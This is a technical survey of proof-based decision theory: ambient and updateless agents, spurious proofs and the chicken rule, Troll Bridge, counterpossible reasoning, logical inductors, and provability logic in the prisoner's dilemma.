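Nesov named the approach ambient decision theory. An ambient agent has no fixed location from which it acts on the world, so it has to find out where its decision makes a difference, which could be in its own body, in a predictor or in a distant copy. Yudkowsky's theory also lets a decision act in several places, but someone has to draw the graph showing where. Dai's agent infers the places with an unspecified subroutine, and Slepnev's uses a proof search instead.

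The agent's proofs also generate the alternatives to the actual world. For an agent that takes one box, "world2() = 1,000" is false and contradicts the code, but the agent cannot derive the contradiction in the time it has, so the statement still looks like a coherent possibility to it. The problem specifies one world and how to compute its utility, and the agent compares what it can prove under different assumptions about itself, so nobody has to list possible worlds in advance or assign each a value.

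#### Preference as a definition

A reader objected that two programs that compute the same thing should express the same preference, however they are written. But a world program without inputs computes only a single number. For an agent that takes one box, `world2()` returns the same number as the program `return 1000000`, which gives the agent nothing to control. Nesov replied that the number's definition matters, not its value. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev accepts that a proof of good behaviour may fail when someone replaces the world program with another that returns the same value.

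Nesov then dropped the requirement that the world be a program. In his more general version, the agent reasons in a theory such as PA or set theory with two added constants, A for its actual action and U for the actual utility. One set of axioms defines A, and another, which he called the agent's preference, defines U. Moral arguments now have the form A = *a* ⇒ U = *u*, and U can be any mathematical object, as long as the agent can rank its possible values.

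The agent may also be able to prove many moral arguments at once. Suppose the action is a number from 0 to a million and the world program returns agent() × (10 − agent()). The single theorem U = A × (10 − A) covers every action, and the agent can use simple algebra to find the best one, A = 5, which gives a utility of 25. Nesov defined a utility function as a function F such that the agent can prove F(A) = U and can calculate F(*a*) for each possible action *a*. The second condition rules out a function that always returns U, whatever U is, because such a function would be useless for comparing actions.

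The agent can prove only one such function. If it proved two, F and G, that differed at an action *a*, then A = *a* would imply that U has two different values, so the agent would have refuted A = *a*. The argument about Newcomb's problem rules this out. The agent derives its utility function from separate definitions of itself and of what it values, whereas in standard decision theory someone has to supply the function at the start.

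#### When no exact value is provable

In a comment under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev, whose forum name is cousin_it, gave an example of why axioms can do more than a program. An agent chooses between action A, which pays $5, and action B, which pays $10. Either way, it gets another $1 if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. A program that searches for a contradiction will never finish if PA is consistent, but axioms can still define the utility. B is obviously better, yet an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove an exact utility for either action, because it cannot settle whether it will get the extra dollar.

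Nesov suggested letting moral arguments mention sets of values. For example, if the agent can prove that A gives 5 or 6 and that B gives 10 or 11, B is clearly better. Another reader replied with a harder case, based on the open question of whether P = NP. Most experts think P ≠ NP. Action A pays $5, plus $6 if someone eventually proves that P ≠ NP. Action B pays $10, plus $5 if someone eventually proves that P = NP. The sets are {5, 11} and {10, 15}, which seem to favour B. But if the experts are right and someone finds the proof, A pays $11 and B pays $10. The sets omit how likely each value is and which values of A and B occur together.

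*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) uses lower bounds instead. Its agent looks for proofs of A = *a* ⇒ U ≥ *u* and takes the action with the highest bound. If everything the theory proves is true, the agent gets at least the amount proved for its action. In Newcomb's problem it can prove a bound of 1,000,000 for taking one box, and it can only receive that much by taking one box. This rule also handles Slepnev's example, where the bounds are 5 and 10. In the case about P and NP the bounds are the same, so the agent would choose B however confident it was that P ≠ NP.

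An agent may also find no useful proof before its search ends. Slepnev suggested that it could then act at random. A reader proposed looking for proofs of "if X and agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*", where X is any unproved assumption, and giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out, and the reader agreed, that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any utility. So a proof-based agent still needs a way to judge which unproved assumptions are plausible, and the algorithm doesn't provide one.

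### Turning the agent into a formula

Proofs about A require a definition of A in the language of arithmetic. For an agent that always stops, Gödel's coding provides a formula w(*x*) that means "the agent's program returns *x*". If the agent returns 1, for example, PA proves w(1) and disproves w(2). The axiom w(A) then defines A as the value the agent returns.

It follows that PA proves A = 1, but the agent doesn't find this proof. It has to stop searching and act at some point, so it proves only some of what PA can prove. It also can't act on the symbol A directly. Its program connects expressions such as "1" and "2" to actions, and "do A" would only mean "do whatever you are going to do".

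Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, leaves the program out and writes the agent as a formula from the start. The formula takes two inputs: the code number of a world, which pays two players, and an index *i*, which is 0 or 1 and tells the agent which player's payoff counts. The output is C or D. Apart from a safeguard against proofs about the agent's own choice, the rule is:

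- Choose C if, for some numbers *a* and *b* with *a* > *b*, PA proves that choosing C gives player *i* a payoff of *a* and choosing D gives *b*.
- Otherwise choose D.

This definition is circular, because what the agent chooses depends on what PA proves about its choice. Nisan first writes the rule for an arbitrary formula ψ in place of the agent. The diagonal lemma then provides a formula that PA proves equivalent to the rule applied to that formula. The same method produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem.

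No program can carry out this rule in general, because it depends on whether a proof of any length exists. The agent's choice is therefore definable but not computable. Nisan at first called an earlier stage of the construction computable, but corrected this after a discussion with a reader. The rule's advantage is that it needs no limit on proof length, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* criticises as an arbitrary constant unrelated to the world.

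If C simply yields *a* and D yields *b*, Nisan proves that the agent chooses C exactly when *a* > *b*, assuming that the arithmetic is consistent. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma between the agent with index 0 and the agent with index 1, both cooperate. The index makes this formula an example of what Nesov described in 2009, a general definition that becomes a specific agent once its input is filled in. But the index is a very simple kind of observation, since it only tells the agent which player it is.

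### An action that is itself a program

Otherwise, the agents in this section have no observations. Their programs are constant, whereas the 2009 proposal was about programs with observations and actions as open inputs. When a reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* asked about inputs, Nesov replied that observations were not part of the model, but that the agent could return a program with parameters instead of a single action. Such an agent in effect chooses, without observing anything, a plan for how to act on each possible observation.

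Counterfactual mugging shows how this would work. The code is a reconstruction, with a perfect predictor and the average over the coin written into the world program:

```
def world():
    rule = agent()
    if rule("heads") == "pay":
        return (0 + 10100) / 2
    return (100 + 100) / 2
```

The agent can prove that returning a rule that pays on heads gives 5,050 and that returning one that refuses gives 100, so it returns a rule that pays. The coin matters only after that, when "heads" is filled in and the rule resolves to "pay". The agent never considers whether paying is a good idea given heads, so it never reconsiders its choice. As in Dai's approach, the agent chooses a whole map from inputs to outputs, here using a proof search to evaluate the maps.

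So far, filling in the observation produces an action, whereas the 2009 comment spoke of states of knowledge. Nesov's next remark comes closer to that by describing the choice as a "parametrized constructor for new agents", which then make further choices, again without parameters. Under *Another attempt to explain UDT* he wrote that observations construct new agents that can affect different parts of the environment, and are not new knowledge. On this view, seeing heads replaces the agent with a constant program that has "heads" written into its code. That program is a specific state in the sense of the 2009 proposal, and it can still search for proofs.

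The new agent has to keep the old preference, which averages over both sides of the coin, or it would refuse to pay. Nesov therefore held that preference never changes and that observations affect only how plans unfold. One reader found it more natural to treat observations as information the agent receives, and expected all the formulations to give the same results.

They may not always do so. In Dai's problem with two copies that have to choose differently, a constructor could turn the original agent into agent 1 and agent 2. If each searches for its own best action, they face the same tie that UDT1 could not break. If the original agent fixes both answers beforehand, the new agents have nothing left to decide. Nesov's comments leave open how much to settle before the observation and how much to leave to the constructed agents.

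### Observations as undefined symbols

Nesov was not satisfied with reducing observations to part of a plan. In a later comment, he said he had been looking for a way to understand their role directly. His idea was that the agent sees the world from within a logical theory in which observations are nonlogical symbols. Logic does not fix the meaning of a nonlogical symbol, such as a name or a predicate, so it has only the meaning the axioms give it. He called the idea trivial to formalise. The participant who had asked about it saw no simple alternative to treating observations as inputs.

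A natural reading of the sentence, again a reconstruction, is that the agent's theory includes a constant *c*, with the single axiom that *c* is either heads or tails. Before the toss, the agent can prove statements that mention *c*, such as "if *c* = heads and A = pay, then the balance is 0". When it sees heads, it adds the axiom *c* = heads, and the statement then applies to its actual situation.

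By the deduction theorem, the theory with *c* = heads added proves a statement P exactly when the original theory proves "if *c* = heads, then P". The agent could therefore have proved beforehand, as a conditional, anything it can prove after looking. One proof with *c* left open can serve many states of knowledge, and observing *c* resolves it into one of them. This fits the 2009 phrase "programs or proofs" better than anything else in ambient decision theory, because observing resolves the agent's knowledge as well as its action.

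It also makes it possible to say exactly when adding an observation does harm. Take two definitions of U in counterfactual mugging. This is what the agent can prove once it has added *c* = heads:

| Definition of U | If A = pay | If A = refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The balance on the side where the coin landed | 0 | 100 |
| The average balance over both sides | 5,050 | 100 |

The first definition contains *c*, so the new axiom changes what the agent can prove about U, and the agent refuses to pay. With the second, which does not contain *c*, the agent pays. An agent can accept what it sees and still give the updateless answer, provided its preference does not refer to the observation. Nesov's sentence does not include this condition or explain how the agent should choose.

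### Proving a symbol instead of an action

In 2012 Nesov instead used an undefined symbol for the action and called the result a consequentialist formal system. His earlier agents used a neutral theory to prove facts and a separate rule to turn those facts into actions, so anyone who controlled the supply of proofs could control the agent. He proposed building the decision into the theory itself, so that deciding means choosing which theorems the theory has.

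In his example, action 1 gives a utility of 10, action 2 gives 5, and the theory proves all this along with U ≤ 10. The agent has a new symbol B, a statement about which the theory otherwise says nothing, and follows two rules: take action 1 on finding a proof of B, and take action 2 on finding a proof of not-B. The theory contains these rules, since they are part of the definition of A. It also has an axiom for every statement S and every value *u*:

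[(□S → U = *u*) and U ≤ *u*] → S.

Here □ means provable in this theory, new axioms included. The axiom makes S true if proving S would lead to the best possible result. The decision then takes four steps:

1. If the theory proves B, the agent takes action 1 and U = 10. So □B → U = 10.
2. The theory also proves U ≤ 10.
3. By the axiom for B and 10, the theory proves B.
4. The agent finds this proof and takes action 1.

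An ordinary moral argument starts from a premise such as A = 1, which becomes worthless if the theory refutes it. The premise here is □B, which a consistent theory cannot refute, because refuting it would prove that the theory does not prove everything and is therefore consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. If the agent had to prove A = 1, there would be a danger, raised by one reader, that Löb's theorem would let it prove any action, since proving an action would make the agent take it. Here, a proof of B leads to action 1, not to B, so the theory does not have the premise □B → B that Löb's theorem needs.

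The axioms fail for a different reason, which another reader discovered by applying them to the statement 0 = 1. If U = 5, then U ≤ 5 is true, and so is □S → U = 5 for any statement S. The axiom therefore implies S. The same happens if U = 10. Since the theory proves that U is either 5 or 10, it proves every statement, including both B and not-B. Nesov acknowledged the flaw and added a note about it to his proposal.

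The reader suggested replacing the axiom with a rule of inference that lets the theory conclude S only after it has proved the part in brackets. Supposing that U = 5 would then not be enough to conclude S. However, once the theory has proved B, it can also prove that it has proved B, and hence that U = 10. The bracketed part then holds for every S, so the rule proves everything. Nesov had noticed that his axioms behave like this after a decision, and thought this might be harmless because the agent already has the proof it needs by then. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds could still choose correctly, but the theory doesn't guarantee which proof it will find first.

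Even a repaired version would apply only where the agent can prove that some result is the best possible. It would also have trouble with ties, as Nesov showed with Dai's two copies. Suppose copy 1 has a symbol T₁ and copy 2 has a symbol T₂, and each copy chooses A if the theory proves its symbol and B if the theory refutes it. The copies would earn the full $10 each if the theory proved either "T₁ and not T₂" or "T₂ and not T₁". The axioms support both statements, which contradict each other. If the theory proves both, it can no longer predict what the copies will do, but the axioms do not apply without that prediction. Nesov could not say what the copies would choose.

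## When an agent can prove what it will do

The agents in the previous section compare implications of the form "A = *a* implies U = *u*". This comparison is informative only while their theory leaves the action A open. If PA proves that A is not *a*, it also proves "A = *a* implies U = *u*" for every utility *u*, so these implications don't show whether *a* would have been a good choice.

Nesov's 2009 proposal already treated the action as a variable. But an agent with access to its own code can try to calculate the variable's value, and this causes a problem if it succeeds before it has chosen. The problem comes from logic alone, unlike Garrabrant's argument that an agent cannot know its own action, which depended on his definition of knowledge. A similar problem arises with probabilities, because an agent finds the expected utility of *a* by dividing the probability of "*a* and this outcome"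 by the probability of *a*. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it will not take *a* has to divide 0 by 0.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world program returns whatever amount the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since the $10 bill is worth more. But let P be the statement

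(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

PA can then reason about the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false, so it implies U = 0, and the second half of P is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. In symbols, PA has proved □P → P.
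6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Step 2 assumes that the agent finds any proof that exists. If the agent stops searching after a fixed time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The agent then takes the $5 if its search is long enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it and leaves the $10 bill on the table. More thinking would not help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake.

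They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Suppose instead that it tries short proofs first and takes whichever bill they show to be better. It then takes the $10, because the shortest proofs use the amounts written in the world program. But if the world program does a long calculation before returning the same amounts, a spurious proof can be shorter than the intended one, because only the intended proof has to follow the calculation.

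### How the search order decides

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when a certain kind of agent makes this mistake. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action would give. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, or the last such action in its list if there is a tie.

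Suppose the $10 bill comes last, and the agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
2. Then PA also proves that taking the $10 gives 0, so the agent records 0 for it.
3. The agent records 5 for the $5.
4. So the agent takes the $5, and does not take the $10.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5.

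By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, this agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tries for the $10 is below both 5 and the first utility it tries for the $5. If it tries 0 first for both, it takes the $10, but only because ties go to the $10. If the list were reversed, it would take the $5.

The argument works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Otherwise PA could not get from "there is a proof that the $10 gives 0" to "the agent finds that proof before any other about the $10". An agent that knows this much about its own search is therefore at risk.

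Benson-Tilsen also proves that the agent is guaranteed the best result in every problem of this type if and only if it starts each search with the highest possible utility or with a symbol for something higher. Suppose it starts with the symbol. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the symbol for that action. It would then have to take an action that PA had proved it would not take. This cannot happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. So there is no such proof, and the agent finds only the intended implications.

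### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already made this into an explicit rule in 2011: if an action implies an absurdity, perform it immediately. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent that takes three steps:

1. If PA proves that A is not *a*, for some action *a*, take *a*.
2. For every action *a*, find a *u* such that PA proves A = *a* → U = *u*. If some action has no such *u*, give up.
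3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It is also a diagonal rule, because the agent does whatever its theory proves it won't do.

If PA is sound, the agent never uses the chicken rule, but having the rule keeps the other steps from relying on spurious proofs. Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 gives 0. PA also proves, from the world program, that taking the $10 gives 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

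Slepnev first wrote that a false prediction would make the theory inconsistent. A reader corrected this to unsound, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, and later comments worked out what the argument must assume. For the action that the agent checks first, it is enough that PA is consistent. If PA proved that the agent would not take this action, the agent would take it, and PA would prove that too, making PA inconsistent. But the agent takes the second action under this rule only if PA does not rule out the first, and PA cannot prove that a statement is unprovable in PA without proving its own consistency. With two actions, the rule is safe if PA remains consistent when the axiom that PA is consistent is added.

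The agent cannot prove in PA which action it will take, but anyone who reasons in a stronger theory that proves PA sound, such as standard set theory, can prove that it takes the $10.

No real program has such an oracle, though this matters less if the aim is to define the best action rather than to compute it. Benson-Tilsen worries that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the chicken rule. The agent also gives up whenever some action has no provable utility, which Slepnev expected to happen often in games between different players. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that even an oracle may not be able to determine which of two utilities is larger when they are arbitrary real numbers.

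### The same rule in a formula

The safeguard in Nisan's agents, which are formulas rather than programs, is also a chicken rule. They check D first and then C. Nisan's later proof that two of them cooperate uses this rule in an unexpected way, to show that their choices match even if arithmetic is defective. In this prisoner's dilemma each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. There are three cases:

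- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that neither agent chooses D. Both therefore choose D.
- If PA is consistent but adding the axiom that it is consistent creates a contradiction, the chicken rule makes both choose C.
- Otherwise, an agent chooses C only if PA proves that C is better for it. From this proof PA can derive that the two choices match. The other agent then also has a proof that C is better, and chooses C.

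The choices match in every case, and PA can prove this. Therefore C gives each agent 1 and D gives 0, so both cooperate.

Swapping the labels makes the proof harder, because the agents choose D only by default. If the cooperative move is called D, one has to show that PA has no proof in favour of C. Nisan first left this as a conjecture and later proved it.

### A search that sets its own limit

In 2012 Slepnev found a way to do without the oracle and without a fixed limit on proof length:

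1. Search until there is at least one proof of the form A = *a* → U = *u* for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Check all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that rules out an action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Suppose the agent is choosing between $5 and $10 and first finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 gives 0. A proof has to state its conclusion, which here includes the world program, so L is probably larger than the length of that program. The intended proof that taking the $10 gives 10 is then well within 10^L. Joining the two proofs gives a short proof that the agent does not take the $10. The agent finds this proof in step 2 and takes the $10, which contradicts it. If PA is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof.

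A reader asked why the second search has to be so much longer when a limit of L + 1 might be enough. Nesov replied that the agent could then act on a spurious proof of length L instead of an intended proof of length L + 10, and such a small difference in length is no reason to prefer the spurious one. Slepnev thought L + 1 would probably work in practice, but the larger limit makes it easier to prove that the agent chooses well. It also makes the agent impractical. If step 1 checks proofs of up to 100 symbols, the second search must check proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

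The method fails if a spurious proof is so short that the intended one is longer than 10^L. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a problem, though he had not found one. Demski and Garrabrant's observation about complicated worlds suggests trying a short world program that runs a very long calculation, which lengthens the intended proof much more than the spurious one.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

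An agent that avoids spurious proofs can still lose by proving too much about others. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called agent simulates predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, so it has to reason about the agent in general terms.

Suppose the predictor searches for a short proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. Its theory is sound. The agent can search through much longer proofs, so it can replay the predictor's entire search. These are the possible payoffs:

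| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Opaque box empty** | $0 | $1,000 |

If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove that it is full and that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000. The agent then takes both, which means the predictor's theory has proved something false. A sound theory can't do that, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent proves that too, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't replay the predictor's search might have got $1,000,000.

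The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a formal model by Slepnev in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, as set theory's are stronger than PA's. The proof-based agent takes one box for the right reasons in one case and both boxes in the other.

Slepnev regarded the "agent simulates predictor" problem as slightly unfair. The predictor can follow a short abstract argument but not a long simulation, so the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on what it decides. Still, the agent could do better by ignoring what it has learned about the box. A participant in the discussion asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof above a certain length leads to only $1,000. The agent might find such a proof, but its algorithm has no step for disregarding the other proofs it has found. Nesov suggested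 that an agent should make each decision without knowledge that does not belong to that decision, which would apply here if someone could say which knowledge to exclude.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a related game, also due to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this, so its best option is to write 1. The human gets $9 even though they can't predict the agent in any detail.

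### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem in which Löb's theorem stops an agent from taking a good action. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. But if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll under the bridge will blow it up, an outcome worth −10. As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

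The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing is worth 0 or 10, and so at least as good as staying. Let P be "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The argument in *Troll Bridge*, slightly rearranged, runs as follows in PA:

1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, it must have found a proof that crossing gives 0 or 10.
3. PA can verify that the agent found this proof and crossed. PA therefore proves that U is 0 or 10, and by the supposition it also proves that U is −10.
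4. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U really is −10.
5. So if P is provable, then crossing does give −10. In other words, □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds the proof of P. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing gives anything better, so it stays where it is and gets 0.

The chicken rule does not help an agent that checks crossing first. If the agent crosses because PA has proved that it will not, PA can also prove that it crossed, so PA is again inconsistent and the bridge explodes. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

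One reader thought the refusal was sensible, because an agent that crosses has proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so an agent that crosses should expect an explosion. The objection is that PA's consistency does not depend on what the agent does, yet the agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The implication P correctly describes this agent's code, but it is a much less convincing answer to the question the agent needs to settle, which is what would happen if it crossed a bridge that is in fact safe.

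### Supposing something impossible

Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for deterministic agents needs a way to evaluate counterpossibles, because such an agent can take only one of its actions and supposing that it takes another means supposing something impossible. People seem able to reason sensibly about some counterpossibles. They can work out how internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, and their reasoning would still look good after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But ordinary logic would then let them derive any other conclusion from P = NP equally well.

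One test of this uses a procedure that is meant to find the best action for any given program, not just itself. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions. It returns the first action that PA proves would lead to the outcome. The procedure works well when it evaluates its own choice, because starting with the best outcome has the same effect as the chicken rule.

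The procedure can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that logical implication may be the wrong way to formalise suppositions such as "if the program returned Med". They also ask whether a program that always returns Low, or a rock with "Low" written on it, has alternatives at all.

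Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answers look easy from outside, because whoever writes down a decision problem leaves a gap for the agent and can try different agents in it. The agent has no such gap, though they note that people manage without one. Someone who is sure to take the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." This prediction is absurd but harmless, since the person still takes the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 and never discover its mistake.

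The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing functional decision theory, questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. In this later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent supposes that its decision algorithm has a different output. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible because agents of that kind could exist. The agent would have to set aside its certainty about which algorithm it runs. The proof-based agents cannot easily do this, because they use their own source code to find out which other programs depend on them.

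### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could avoid dividing by 0 by never being completely certain of its action. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a little uncertainty is often not enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still reason badly about the case where it does. The uncertainty may also come from the wrong source. Suppose the left path gives 5 and the right path gives 10, but the agent goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, a loss of 100. Given that it goes right, it expects −90, so it always chooses left. Its mistake is to judge the right path by the accident that would send it there. Demski and Garrabrant describe this mistake, but the figures are a reconstruction.

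A reader of Slepnev's post on the oracle proposed treating each copy of the agent as though it had a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev replied that this works only if the copies' random choices are correlated. Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and each call to its program has a 1% chance of returning "one box" by mistake:

| | Average if it takes one box | Average if it takes both |
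|---|---|---|
| **The two calls err independently** | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| **The two calls always err together** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With independent errors, taking one box is no evidence that the predictor expected it, so the agent keeps taking both.

Another option, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent try each action now and then. If it often faces similar choices, it can learn what each action leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. But exploring shows only what happens when an action comes as a surprise. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the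 interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treat uncertainty about mathematics more systematically. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market where no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can therefore have a reasonable probability for "I will take the $10" before it has worked out whether this is true, so a logical inductor represents an unfinished calculation better than a list of theorems does. But it also learns to predict the agent's habits, so the probability of an action the agent never takes approaches 0, and exploration is again the only source of evidence about that action.

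Whether logical inductors escape Troll Bridge is disputed. One version of the argument assumes an agent that lowers its estimate of the value of crossing as soon as a theorem prover shows that crossing is bad. A critic objected that a limited agent finds only finitely many proofs, so Löb's theorem does not apply to what it can discover. The respondent conceded that the proof might fail for an inductor that comes to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately. The respondent still expected much the same result and called for a more careful check.

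Benson-Tilsen had doubts about extending the chicken rule to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents maintain their properties over time, including whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. Earlier research on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong noted that these obstacles do not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents maintain their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility,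 including several versions of UDT.

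## Provability logic and agents that reason about each other

Two agents that can read each other's code cannot both predict each other by running it, because neither would ever finish. They can use proofs instead, but then each agent's choice may depend on what PA proves about the other's. Provability logic, a branch of modal logic also called GL after Gödel and Löb, often settles such cases in a few lines.

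Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply it to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their simplest agent, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let *p* mean that one FairBot cooperates and *q* that another does. A match between them is a pair of formulas:

p ↔ □q
q ↔ □p

It seems that both could cooperate or both could defect, since either result looks consistent with the formulas. In fact only one is.

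### The rules of GL

The formulas of GL contain variables such as *p*, the usual logical connectives, ⊤ for a true statement, ⊥ for a false one, and □. The axioms are:

- every tautology of propositional logic,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The first rule allows inferring B from A and A → B, and the second allows inferring □A from A. The second axiom is the derivability condition D2, the second rule is D1, and the third axiom is Löb's theorem. D3 follows from these axioms and rules.

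The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that provability in a fixed theory, unlike necessity or knowledge, has a single, unproblematic meaning. One can therefore ask whether the rules of GL are correct, and Robert Solovay proved that they are. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences. *A primer on provability logic* notes that one can therefore show something in GL by arguing informally about PA, without memorising the axioms.

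### Formulas that refer to themselves

An equation such as p ↔ □p describes *p* in terms of itself. Some such equations are useless, because every statement satisfies p ↔ p and none satisfies p ↔ ¬p. In GL, neither problem arises if every *p* on the right-hand side, φ(p), is inside a □. Logicians then call φ(p) modalized in *p*.

**Fixed-point theorem.** If φ(p) is modalized in *p*, there is a formula ψ that does not contain *p* such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). GL also proves that any two such formulas are equivalent.

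Zoe's knowledge-based programs show how much this condition achieves. Of the two that tested what she would do next, one had four implementations and the other had none. With "PA proves" in place of "you know", programs of this kind have exactly one solution:

| Program | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Go out if PA proves that you will | p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| Go out unless PA proves that you will | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
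| Go out if PA proves that you won't | p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |

The formula □⊥ means that PA proves a falsehood, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Assuming it is, Zoe goes out in the first two rows, and in the third she stays in. In the second row, PA cannot prove that she will go out, even though she does. Nothing like this could happen in Halpern and Moses's framework, where an agent always knows its own protocol.

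The theorem also covers several equations at once, as long as every unknown on the right-hand side is inside a □. One can solve the first equation, substitute the solution into the others, and continue. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had an earlier method for finding strategies that fit each other, but Barasz and colleagues note that it often finds several solutions or none.

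### Evaluating a match level by level

A simple way to calculate the solution is to evaluate each formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □A is true exactly when A is true at every lower level, and the other connectives work as usual. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □A is true there, even □⊥. Level 0 corresponds to PA being inconsistent and proving everything.

Every reference to an agent stands inside a □, so what the agents do at one level depends only on lower levels. One can therefore calculate their actions from level 0 upwards without circularity. A boxed formula may switch from true to false but never back, because the level that made it false stays below all later ones. Once no boxed formula changes from one level to the next, none will change again, so with *N* boxed formulas the calculation settles by level *N*.

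The final value is what the agents actually do. To see why, let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves a statement of this kind exactly when the statement is true at every level from *n* upwards. If these theories prove only true statements, then any such statement that holds from some level upwards is true.

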